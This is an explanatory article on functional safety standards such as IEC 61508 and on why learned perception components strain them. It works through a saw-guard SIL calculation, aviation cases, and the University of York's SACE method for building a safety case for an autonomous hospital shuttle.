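# Assurance guidance for autonomous systems and how it differs from functional safety standards

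## What do functional safety standards require, and what do they assume?

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software functions working correctly, and on engineers controlling their failures. Railway signals, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown valves of chemical plants all depend on it. The main reference since 1998 has been IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and many industries have their own version of it. Autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control, now do comparable work using behaviour partly learned from data. Committees developed the older standards with hand-written software in mind, so standards bodies, universities and regulators have produced a second body of guidance for autonomous systems. Its aim is assurance, which is justified confidence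 that a system has a stated property, in this case safety. Much of it borrows from functional safety practice.

A thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Better insulation is not, although it may protect against the same hazard. The example comes from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), a short official introduction to IEC 61508. In functional safety, a hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reduces risk to three questions: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Nobody can reduce risk to zero, so somebody has to decide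 how much is acceptable.

### A guard that stops a machine

IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The hazard analysis finds that the brake must come on before the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second. These two requirements describe the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe the injury could be (an amputation or a bruise) and how often people lift the cover.

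Engineers express that answer as an integrity level, which grades the rigour required according to the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For functions that work continuously or have to act at least once a year, each level has a permitted band of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition. The last column converts each upper limit into years.

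| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |

Functions needed only in a rare emergency have a separate scale, based on the probability that they fail when needed. The upper limit on that probability falls from one in ten at SIL 1 to one in ten thousand at SIL 4.

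*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) follows a very similar function through to a finished design. A circular saw sits behind a door, and opening the door must trigger a switch that cuts the motor's power. IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, applies. The assessor gives severity the top score of 4 (death or a lost arm), then adds the scores for exposure (4), probability of the hazardous event (3) and difficulty of avoiding injury (3) to get 10. For that total and severity, the standard's matrix gives SIL 2.

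The design then has to pass two checks. One concerns structure. The switch fails safely, or detectably, in 92% of cases, which is good enough for a single switch at SIL 2. The contactor, a heavy relay that cuts the current to the motor, manages only 85%, so the designer must fit two of them, either of which can stop the saw alone. The other check is arithmetic. Lundteigen assumes a door that opens once a minute through a 16-hour shift and works out from wear data how often each part fails dangerously. Built-in diagnostics catch 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of a contactor's. What remains undetected is λS = 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the switch and λC = 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ for each contactor. A share β = 10% of contactor failures has a common cause and disables both at once. With T as the interval between full inspections (the result corresponds to about a year), the rate for the whole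 function is:

λS + ((1 − β)λC)²T + βλC ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ + 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That falls inside the SIL 2 band. Almost all of the contactors' share comes from the common-cause term, so a third contactor of the same type would hardly help.

But the figure is reliable only if its inputs are. Lundteigen admits that a door opening every minute is a bit unrealistic, and it does not fit the exposure score of 4, which is for people who enter the danger zone between once a day and once a fortnight. Scoring exposure for a door that opens every minute raises the sum to 11 and the requirement to SIL 3, which the same design does not meet.

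After the calculation, the builder tests the real machine to check that the blade stops in time. The builder then writes a user manual, signs a declaration of conformity that lists the standards applied, and attaches the CE mark that European law requires. The builder may also hire an independent assessor. For components sold into many industries, certifiers such as TÜV and Exida issue certificates against IEC 61508 itself.

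### Where the numbers stop

The calculation above covers only random hardware failures, which come from physical wear or damage. Engineers can give these a rate per hour because large numbers of contactors wear out fairly regularly. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon (a drilling-industry glossary), reproduces an ISO note that gives such a failure a probability of 1 once its conditions occur. Software does not wear out, so Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* lists software faults as systematic.

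The line between random and systematic failures is less clean than the definitions suggest. IEC 61508 ties random hardware failure to degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, objected that a stray photon can flip a bit in memory, which looks random even though nothing has degraded. Still, the distinction determines how the standards treat each kind of fault. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Concepts and Requirements* that the failure-rate bands relate to random hardware failures. The saw's figure of 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ therefore leaves out the chance that somebody wired the switch backwards, wrote 5 mm in the specification where 3 mm was needed, or made a programming error.

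The standards guard against such mistakes by prescribing a rigorous development process. IEC 61508 contains long tables of techniques, each graded for each SIL as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or none of these. For instance, developers must document every step of hardware development at all four levels, but the thoroughness expected rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. Programmers should avoid pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps, because these make code hard to verify. Development follows a V-shaped plan. The team turns requirements into architecture, modules and code down one side, then works up the other, testing modules, then their integration, then the whole system against the original requirements. Assessors from outside the project review the work at set stages. According to Lundteigen, the purpose is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared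 with the failure rate that the SIL allows.

So when a supplier offers SIL 3 software, it means that the supplier's engineers followed the practices the standard prescribes for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains the reasoning. IEC 61508 lists 16 desirable properties of safety software, including completeness, predictability and freedom from faults, and sets over 200 requirements for the development process that is meant to produce them. (A third edition is due in late 2026 or early 2027.) The assumption that a careful process yields a product with few faults is based on experience. It is reasonable for hand-written code, but it isn't quantified. Lundteigen suspects that IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3 because even very rare human errors would no longer be negligible compared with a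 SIL 4 failure rate.

### The 4+1 principles

The standards differ a great deal in vocabulary and detail, but *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies four principles they have in common, plus one that applies to all four.

| Principle | What typically meets it |
|---|---|
| 1. Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards | Hazard analysis of the whole system, such as fault trees, leading to requirements against specific failure modes |
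| 2. Maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail | Tracing each requirement to the next level down, with validation at every step |
| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Testing, expert review and mathematical proof, usually in combination |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Analysis of how design decisions could go wrong, plus practices that prevent or catch coding errors |
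| 4+1. Match the confidence to the software's contribution to risk | Integrity levels, with more and stronger evidence at higher levels |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of Principle 2 with a crash. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its spoilers, the wing panels that help slow an aircraft on the runway, must never open in flight, so the software released them only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the ground slid on the water without reaching that speed. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers shut. Two of the 70 people on board died. The high-level requirement was sound and the software met its detailed specification exactly, but the specification did not correctly capture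 what "on the ground" meant. Hawkins and colleagues find the standards strong on tracing requirements from one level to the next and weaker on checking that their intent is preserved.

They find a larger gap at principle 4. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth began to give false warnings while its autopilot behaved dangerously. An accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. After a restart, the software had no record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, it went back to the broken sensor. No requirement described this behaviour, which resulted from a design decision. Hazard analysis of the software itself might have anticipated it, but the standards discuss such analysis less than anything else in the principles. The standards treat safety analysis as system-level work and leave software teams to show that the software meets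 the requirements they receive.

The paper illustrates the cross-cutting principle by comparing two computers. No other system can take over if the Boeing 777's primary flight computer fails, so it needed triple redundancy and the strongest kind of evidence, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the requirement on the software could be lower.

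### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is the generic functional safety standard. Manufacturers use it directly, and sector committees adapt it. ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. Its levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, depend partly on whether the driver could still control the vehicle. In aviation, DO-178C covers airborne software, and its companion ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Their development assurance levels (DAL) depend mainly on how severe a failure would be. EN 50716 covers railway software in Europe, where it replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

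### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It explains why the system is safe, which test reports and certificates alone do not. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) traces the name to the idea of arguing as in a court of law. Early safety cases were almost entirely narrative text, and according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from the UK's national research assessment, readers had trouble following them. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised a graphical alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

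For the guarded blade, the top goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, might be "The machine is acceptably safe to clean." A context note beside it limits the claim to trained operators who follow the manual. The strategy under the goal describes how the argument proceeds, in this case "Argument over each identified hazard." An assumption attached to the strategy states that "All credible hazards have been identified", which matters because nothing in the argument supports it. Narrower goals appear below the strategy. The goal "Lifting the cover by more than 5 mm stops the blade within one second" has a circle beneath it, called a solution, that points to the report of the stopping-time tests. The goal "The stopping function meets SIL 2" rests on the failure-rate calculation and the assessor's report on the development process.

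The notation helps readers identify the weak point in an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that it does not make the argument true, and how much confidence a finished safety case deserves is disputed. But the format prescribes no particular kind of evidence, which partly explains why so much of the newer guidance uses it.

### What all this takes for granted

The approach assumes that people can write down the required behaviour beforehand, as with the five millimetres and one second specified for the saw guard. It also assumes that engineers can trace that requirement to particular wiring and lines of code, and that a tester can compare the product with the specification and get a clear yes or no. These assumptions suit a saw guard very well. The approach does not assume that testing is exhaustive. IEC accepts that complexity makes it impossible in practice to find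 every failure mode or test all possible behaviour.

The approach also usually assumes that there is a fallback when the function fails. For machinery, the fallback is a defined safe state, usually standstill, and the saw calculation depends on it. Lundteigen could leave out the failures that diagnostics detect because detection stops the saw. If stopping were no remedy, those failures would count too, and the same formula would give about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than three times as much. Elsewhere the fallback is a competent human. The 777's crew got back to Perth by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the aircraft themselves, but the pilots at Warsaw had no way to override the software. A driverless car on a motorway has no human at the wheel and no state that is always safe, because stopping in a live lane is itself a hazard.

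A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour was fitted to data by machine learning rather than written out by engineers. The standard example is a camera system that recognises pedestrians. Developers collect labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Myklebust and colleagues call this an indirect implementation of the specification, and it causes most of the difficulties with the older standards.

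The other new term is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, such as roads, weather and speeds. The builder of a saw must also define its limits of use, but a workshop is small and its owner largely controls it. An ODD such as "city streets by day, without snow, up to 50 km/h" includes cyclists, roadworks and many things that nobody has listed.

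Several frameworks now try to deal with such systems. York's SACE is a method for building the safety case of a whole autonomous system, and its AMLAS does the same for a single machine-learning component. The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes a set of assurance objectives as SCSC-153. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles without a human supervisor. Also for road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence, and ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole. ISO/IEC TR 5469 links AI to functional safety across industries. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, has developed what it calls learning assurance, and a joint European and American committee is drafting ED-324/ARP6983. The UN's June 2026 regulations on automated driving bring some of the same ideas into law.

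## Why does learned behaviour not fit those standards?

One example is a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital site at up to 20 km/h. A camera films the road, and a neural network detects pedestrians in the images. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. There can be millions of them, and they come from training on labelled photographs. If the network misses somebody, the shuttle may not brake. Safety engineers would like to apply the 4+1 principles to this detector as they would to any other safety software, but they have difficulty with every principle.

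### Specifying a pedestrian

Principle 1 calls for writing the safety requirements, and part of that is easy. A shuttle that brakes at 2 m/s², gently enough for standing passengers, needs 7.7 m to stop from 20 km/h, and half a second of processing adds 2.8 m. The network must therefore detect any pedestrian in the shuttle's path from at least 10.5 m away, which looks as exact as the saw guard's 5 mm.

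ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, because its V model has engineers verify each refinement against the level above. A category such as "pedestrian" is difficult to specify completely. The rule "upright, on two legs, between one and two metres tall" excludes toddlers and wheelchair users but includes a shop mannequin. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of ISO 26262, there is evidence that rules capture human categories like this one only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest.

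This difficulty is also the reason for using machine learning. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts the lack of an explicit specification as an advantage of neural networks, since it suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends that the standard treat the two kinds of function differently. It can require conventional programming where a function can be fully specified, but for perception it should accept machine learning and relax the demand for a complete specification. On the shuttle, programmers would then write the stopping-distance calculation by hand and use a neural network to detect pedestrians.

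### Tracing the requirement

Principle 2 is about preserving a requirement's intent as it is broken down into detail. In hand-written software, an engineer can point to the lines that implement the 10.5 m and trace them back to the requirement, but a network has no comparable lines. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) assume that mapping weights to particular functions is practically impossible, because an algorithm sets the values and people cannot read the result. They conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

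*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects a training set as a substitute for a specification, even though the training photographs carry much of the designers' intent. If the photographs were the specification, engineers would have nothing to check them against. For example, if the photographs for a system used at a hospital included no wheelchair users, a network that never detected wheelchair users would still meet its specification. Engineers therefore need requirements for the data that are separate from the data, such as "include wheelchair users from all sides, in daylight and at dusk". These requirements help a good deal, but somebody still has to think of each case to include.

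### Testing a network

Reviewers cannot confirm that the detector satisfies its requirements (Principle 3), because nobody can interpret its weights. Formal proof looks unpromising too. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week of discussion among safety and machine-learning specialists at Schloss Dagstuhl. The participants thought it unlikely that formal modelling of neural networks would become feasible, although formal verification had already worked for decision-making and path-planning components. Requirements concern people and roads, but a network receives pixels, and nobody has a reliable way to translate between the two.

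Engineers also have to decide when to stop testing. For hand-written code, they rely partly on structural coverage. They write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute. If no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. DO-178C has three such measures, which become stricter as the level rises, from running every statement at least once to showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

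These measures work because hand-written programs have different branches for different behaviours. A network has hardly any branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, and the weights determine its behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage, so for the shuttle, one photograph of an empty road would be enough.

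Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond above a set threshold to at least one test input. In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code lines for every network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to satisfy, but that does not make it a measure of safety. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between such metrics and a network's performance or its resistance to images altered to fool it. A better metric might not help either, because the units respond to whatever the network learned in training. If wheelchair users are missing from both the training and the test photographs, the tests can exercise every unit without showing how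 the network responds to wheelchair users.

### The errors that remain

Principle 4 concerns hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. For conventional parts, engineers know where to look because they have fault models, which are tested accounts of how things go wrong, such as contactors welding shut or programmers forgetting to reset variables. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that nobody has a validated equivalent for learned models. The shuttle's developers know which photographs they chose, who labelled them and when they stopped training, but no theory connects those decisions to particular dangerous mistakes.

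Some mistakes will remain whatever the engineers do. Each one fits the definition of a systematic failure, since the same image produces the same error every time. Unusually for systematic failures, nobody can list the conditions that trigger them, so engineers have to describe them by their frequency, which depends on where the shuttle drives. Suppose the detector misses one in five wheelchair users but only one in 1,000 other pedestrians. On a shopping street where one person in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, it misses about 12 people in every 10,000. At the hospital, where one person in 20 uses a wheelchair, it misses about 110 in every 10,000. The software is the same in both places. Because nothing in it is broken, ISO 21448 treats such shortcomings separately, as functional insufficiencies.

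Learned behaviour also makes it harder to apply the extra principle, matching confidence to risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the ExamAI project, considers adding tables for particular kinds of AI to the existing SIL-graded tables in IEC 61508. For the grades to keep their meaning, the new SIL 3 techniques would have to work as well for AI as the existing ones do for programmed software. The standards define no way to measure whether they do. Learned components also lack the long track record that makes up for the missing measure in hand-written code.

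### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes it as a lack of the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do. The paper links it to gaps in holding people morally responsible for harm and in compensating the victims.

Troubitsyna and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for the distance between an engineer's understanding of the task and the features that a network bases its decisions on. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* usefully separates intended, specified and implemented behaviour. If the shuttle's designers forget wheelchair users, their specification falls short of their intention, as it would with hand-written code. If they remember and supply plenty of photographs, but the network learns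 to recognise wheelchairs by the blue upholstery that this hospital buys, the specification is reasonable and the implementation departs from it.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists automated vehicles on American roads that got stuck in wet concrete at a construction site, failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles, or hit a pedestrian in a complex situation. Developers usually respond by adding a function. For emergency vehicles, they are working on software that detects a siren, determines its direction and distinguishes it from a fake. Each addition deals with one known case, but it makes the vehicle more complicated and leaves other rare situations unaddressed.

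### The Statement of Concerns

Aviation's standards bodies described most of these gaps in 2021. The European body, EUROCAE, set up a working group on AI in June 2019, which joined with a committee of its American counterpart, SAE International, and grew to more than 500 engineers. Their first product was the Statement of Concerns (AIR6988 at SAE, ER-022 at EUROCAE), a report assessing whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning. SAE International published it on 30 April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), EUROCAE's announcement of the European edition, describes the report as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying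 AI*, in *Aviation Week*, reported its conclusion that certifying AI in safety-critical systems would need new means of compliance.

The report is only available to buy, but Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns. Several closely match the shuttle's problems: data replaces written requirements, gaps in the training data lead to unintended behaviour, that behaviour is hard to find with conventional verification, and neither designers nor users can readily explain it. Another concern is how a learned component works with conventional ones. The shuttle's brake controller needs a yes or a no, but the network might output 0.83. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless braking, which can injure standing passengers.

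In the conference keynote *EUROCAE WG114*, three of the working group's leaders, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), used pedestrian detection as their example of a problem that is difficult to specify. They expected to issue a first standard in 2022. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), so the group evidently took much longer to agree on how to fill the gaps than to agree on what they were.

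### Three separate problems

The shuttle combines learning from data, an open environment and the absence of a human supervisor. Discussions of AI safety often treat these as one problem. Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* lists inductive learning, complex requirements and the missing driver as separate challenges to ISO 26262. A simple way to distinguish them is to ask which would remain if programmers had written all of the shuttle's software by hand.

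The system would still have no human supervisor. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for decades, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) attributes its good record partly to barriers that keep people off the tracks and signalling that controls the trains. On a road, the lack of a driver changes the risk assessment. Koopman and Wagner ask what value to enter for controllability, one of the factors that determine an ASIL, when there is no driver. If the vehicle is rated as uncontrollable, more hazards receive higher ASILs.

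*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that reads the signs beside taxiways. Its developers aimed for level C on aviation's assurance scale, where A is the most demanding. They note that the level could rise to B or A if the same output feeds the decisions of an autonomous aircraft. Removing the pilot can therefore raise the standard of proof even if the network stays the same.

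The open environment would also remain a problem if the software were written by hand. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector would still have to define a pedestrian, and would probably do it worse than the network. McDermid and colleagues regard decisions by a machine without human understanding of the world as the most fundamental challenge, and machine learning as secondary, though very important. They give the example of driving from York to London. A human given that instruction fills in the details on the way, whereas a machine's developers have to settle them in advance.

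Troubitsyna and colleagues likewise call the operating environment the primary source of uncertainty. Nobody will think of every situation, and not knowing about the missed ones can lead to unjustified confidence in the assurance. A safety case for the saw could reasonably assume that "all credible hazards have been identified", but that assumption is much weaker in a case for the shuttle, however its software was developed.

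Removing the learned behaviour would eliminate the problems specific to learning: unreadable weights, uninformative code coverage and the missing fault model. It would also eliminate most of the shuttle's ability to detect people.

### What the existing standards can still cover

A trained network is still software, and once developers freeze its weights, it gives the same answer to the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Programmers can follow DO-178C when writing the code that runs it, and hardware engineers can follow DO-254, the equivalent for airborne electronics. Testers can check that the version on board reproduces the one that came out of training. This check matters because developers usually train networks on powerful machines, with tools unsuited to an aircraft.

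*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) anticipates no change to European aviation regulation as long as all learning happens before deployment. It attributes the shortfall to the standards' guidance on how to show compliance. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an assessment in which about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. The majority did apply, but this count gives minor and vital methods equal weight.

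Dmitriev and colleagues tested the argument objective by objective for level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C sets any. In their scheme, the system engineers train the network and hand it over as a finished design. Its arithmetic serves as the detailed, low-level requirements, from which programmers write code in the usual way. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary text, and testers check the software against them. Under these assumptions, standard methods can meet every applicable objective. This works largely because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. Level D is for software whose failure has minor effects, so it would not cover a detector whose failure could let a shuttle run somebody over. The team left higher levels for future work.

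There is also a practical precedent at level D. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. *Runway Sign Classifier* reaches level C, one level higher, by adding protection in the surrounding architecture and assurance techniques specific to machine learning.

The existing standards therefore have some room for neural networks. Conventional practice can give good grounds for believing that the shuttle's computer carries out exactly the calculation that training produced, but it leaves open whether that calculation gives the right answers for the people outside the hospital. The altitude network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could check its answers against correct ones. For pedestrians, they have only the labels that people attached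 to a finite set of photographs. Determinism also helps less here than it did with the saw, because the camera will almost never record exactly the same image twice, and a slight change in the light may change the answer.

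## How is a safety case built for a whole autonomous system?

A safety case for the hospital shuttle must cover its pedestrian detector, how the shuttle responds to the detector's output, and how it behaves in conditions it wasn't designed for. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published SACE, its method for building such a case, in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, each of which produces part of the safety case.

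SACE supplements conventional safety engineering. It assumes the manufacturer already has a system safety process like the one in ARP4754A, the edition before ARP4754B. In such a process, engineers trace safety requirements down through the design, test at each level of integration and look for common causes of failure. SACE covers the parts that autonomy changes, from the initial concept to subsystem requirements. It leaves components that use machine learning to AMLAS.

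### The top of the argument

SACE supplies argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for the developers to fill in. For the shuttle, the top of the argument would look like this:

- The shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - It is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context.
    - The developers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario.
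      - The shuttle's design satisfies its safe operating concept, a specification of safe behaviour.
  - It remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

The safety case for the guarded blade needed only a context note in place of the last branch. A shuttle, however, can leave its operating context without anyone deciding it should, for example when fog comes down.

The claim about hazardous scenarios is weak if the developers missed some of them. SACE uses assurance claim points, drawn as small black squares, to mark where the main argument depends on an input such as this list. At each point, the developers must add a separate argument for trusting the input. The blade's safety case assumed that its hazard list was complete, whereas SACE requires the developers to argue that they analysed all the relevant decisions and interactions, and that a validation exercise, such as an independent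 review or a simulation, supports the result. Many of the SACE patterns are confidence arguments of this kind.

This is an improvement, because a reviewer can now challenge the hazard list directly. But the evidence still consists of a record of careful work and a second opinion. One of the patterns includes the claim that the developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant operating scenarios, although Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list them all for an open environment such as an urban street. To use that pattern honestly, developers of a road vehicle would have to make a weaker claim.

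| Stage | What the developers produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Descriptions of the autonomous capabilities, operating domain and operating scenarios, with validation reports | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Decision analysis, list of hazardous scenarios, validation report | The list contains all the hazardous scenarios |
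| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole system, any restricted modes, justification report | Meeting the concept sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, justification report | Each level captures the intent of the level above |
| 5. Design | Design for each level, log of decisions, justification, independent review | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements |
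| 6. Hazardous failures | Safety analysis, followed by design changes, new requirements or operating limits | The developers acceptably manage the failures that the design could cause |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Assessments of the boundary and of transitions across it, minimum risk strategy, verification report | The system remains sufficiently safe outside its context |
| 8. Verification | Strategy, plan, log and results | Evidence shows that the system satisfies each safety requirement |

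The stages feed back into one another. If a design review in stage 5 reveals a new hazard, the developers return to stage 2 and rework everything that depends on it.

### Describing the operating context

In stage 1, the developers define what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people. For example, an office delivery robot might carry packages but rely on a human to load them. The developers then write the operational domain model (ODM), which is SACE's more general version of the ODD, and describe scenarios that could occur within it.

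The hard part of writing an ODM is choosing the level of detail. If the office robot's ODM lists only "walls", it doesn't distinguish translucent walls, which laser sensors may not detect. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues want separate entries for adults and children, and at a hospital, wheelchair users would need one too. But each new entry increases the number of combinations. Ten kinds of road user, five kinds of weather and four kinds of lighting already make 200 combinations, without accounting for how anyone moves.

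### Analysing decisions for hazards

Conventional hazard analysis mostly starts from a function that fails. Stage 2 of SACE also covers systems that work as built but make bad decisions. One of its examples is an insulin pump that correctly detects a rise in the patient's blood sugar but doesn't change the infusion rate.

The developers break each operating scenario into steps. At some steps, the system needs a fact about its surroundings, which the developers write as a yes-or-no question. At others, it has to choose between actions. For each choice, the developers combine the real state of the world, the system's "belief state" (what its software currently represents as true) and the available options, and record the outcome.

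Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h towards a crossing without traffic lights outside the outpatient entrance. It has to determine whether anybody is on the crossing, and it can hold its speed, slow to 10 km/h or stop.

| Person on crossing? | Shuttle's belief | Hold 20 km/h | Slow to 10 km/h | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe, by luck |
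| No | Yes | Safe | Safe | Needless stop: a passenger may fall, or a cyclist may hit the shuttle from behind |
| No | No | Safe | Safe | The same needless stop |

A hazardous scenario in SACE always combines an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision, such as "the shuttle is approaching the crossing, with a person on it, and holds its speed". It leaves out what the system believes about its surroundings, because the result is the same whether or not the shuttle detected the person. A wrong belief is only one possible cause. McDermid and colleagues describe two further York methods for identifying causes separately. One covers errors in the system's representation of its surroundings, and the other covers decisions that would be wrong even if that representation were perfect.

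The developers can then grade the outcomes by severity. A collision that bruises a healthy adult might kill a frail patient, and a wet road makes a collision worse by lengthening the braking distance.

The yes-or-no format has no place for a correct answer that comes too late. If the network detects the wheelchair user at 6 m instead of the required 10.5 m, the shuttle travels 2.8 m while processing the image. Braking at 2 m/s² over the remaining 3.2 m, it still hits the person at about 15 km/h. The developers would have to add "detected late" as a separate state. The tables also grow quickly. This one has 12 outcomes for one person, but it would have 48 if it tracked a pedestrian and a cyclist separately, and 192 with a third road user. In practice, somebody has to decide which combinations to leave out, and the justification at the assurance claim point has to cover that decision too.

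### From safe behaviour to a design

The safe operating concept in stage 3 turns the hazardous scenarios into requirements on behaviour that an outsider could observe. For the crossing, it might state: "When approaching a crossing, the shuttle shall slow to 10 km/h until it has confirmed that the crossing is clear." It would not mention the brakes, which belong to a later level of design. The lower speed also makes detection easier, since the shuttle needs only about 3.3 m to stop from 10 km/h, including the distance it travels during processing.

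The concept may include a reduced operating domain, which is a narrower set of conditions in which the system can operate after something has gone wrong. If a shuttle's long-range sensors fail, for instance, it may continue slowly to a safe place using its short-range sensors. Alternatively, the developers can keep the conditions the same and restrict what the system does by itself.

In Stage 4, the developers break the requirements down level by level. Besides linking each requirement to the one above it, they must explain why meeting the lower requirements would achieve the purpose of the higher one, which is the check that would have mattered at Warsaw. Bought-in parts can complicate the breakdown. If no available camera can meet its requirement, the developers may have to add another sensor and divide the requirements up again.

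In stage 5, the developers justify the design. SACE distinguishes fault tolerance, which deals with anticipated failures inside the system, from robustness, which deals with unspecified adverse conditions in its surroundings. Robustness usually depends on redundancy, but the redundant parts need to differ because two identical cameras, for example, have the same weaknesses in the same light. The developers may also add a runtime monitor, a separate function that tracks a component in operation and triggers a safe response when a limit is crossed. Hawkins and colleagues consider setting the right limits one of the biggest difficulties with monitors.

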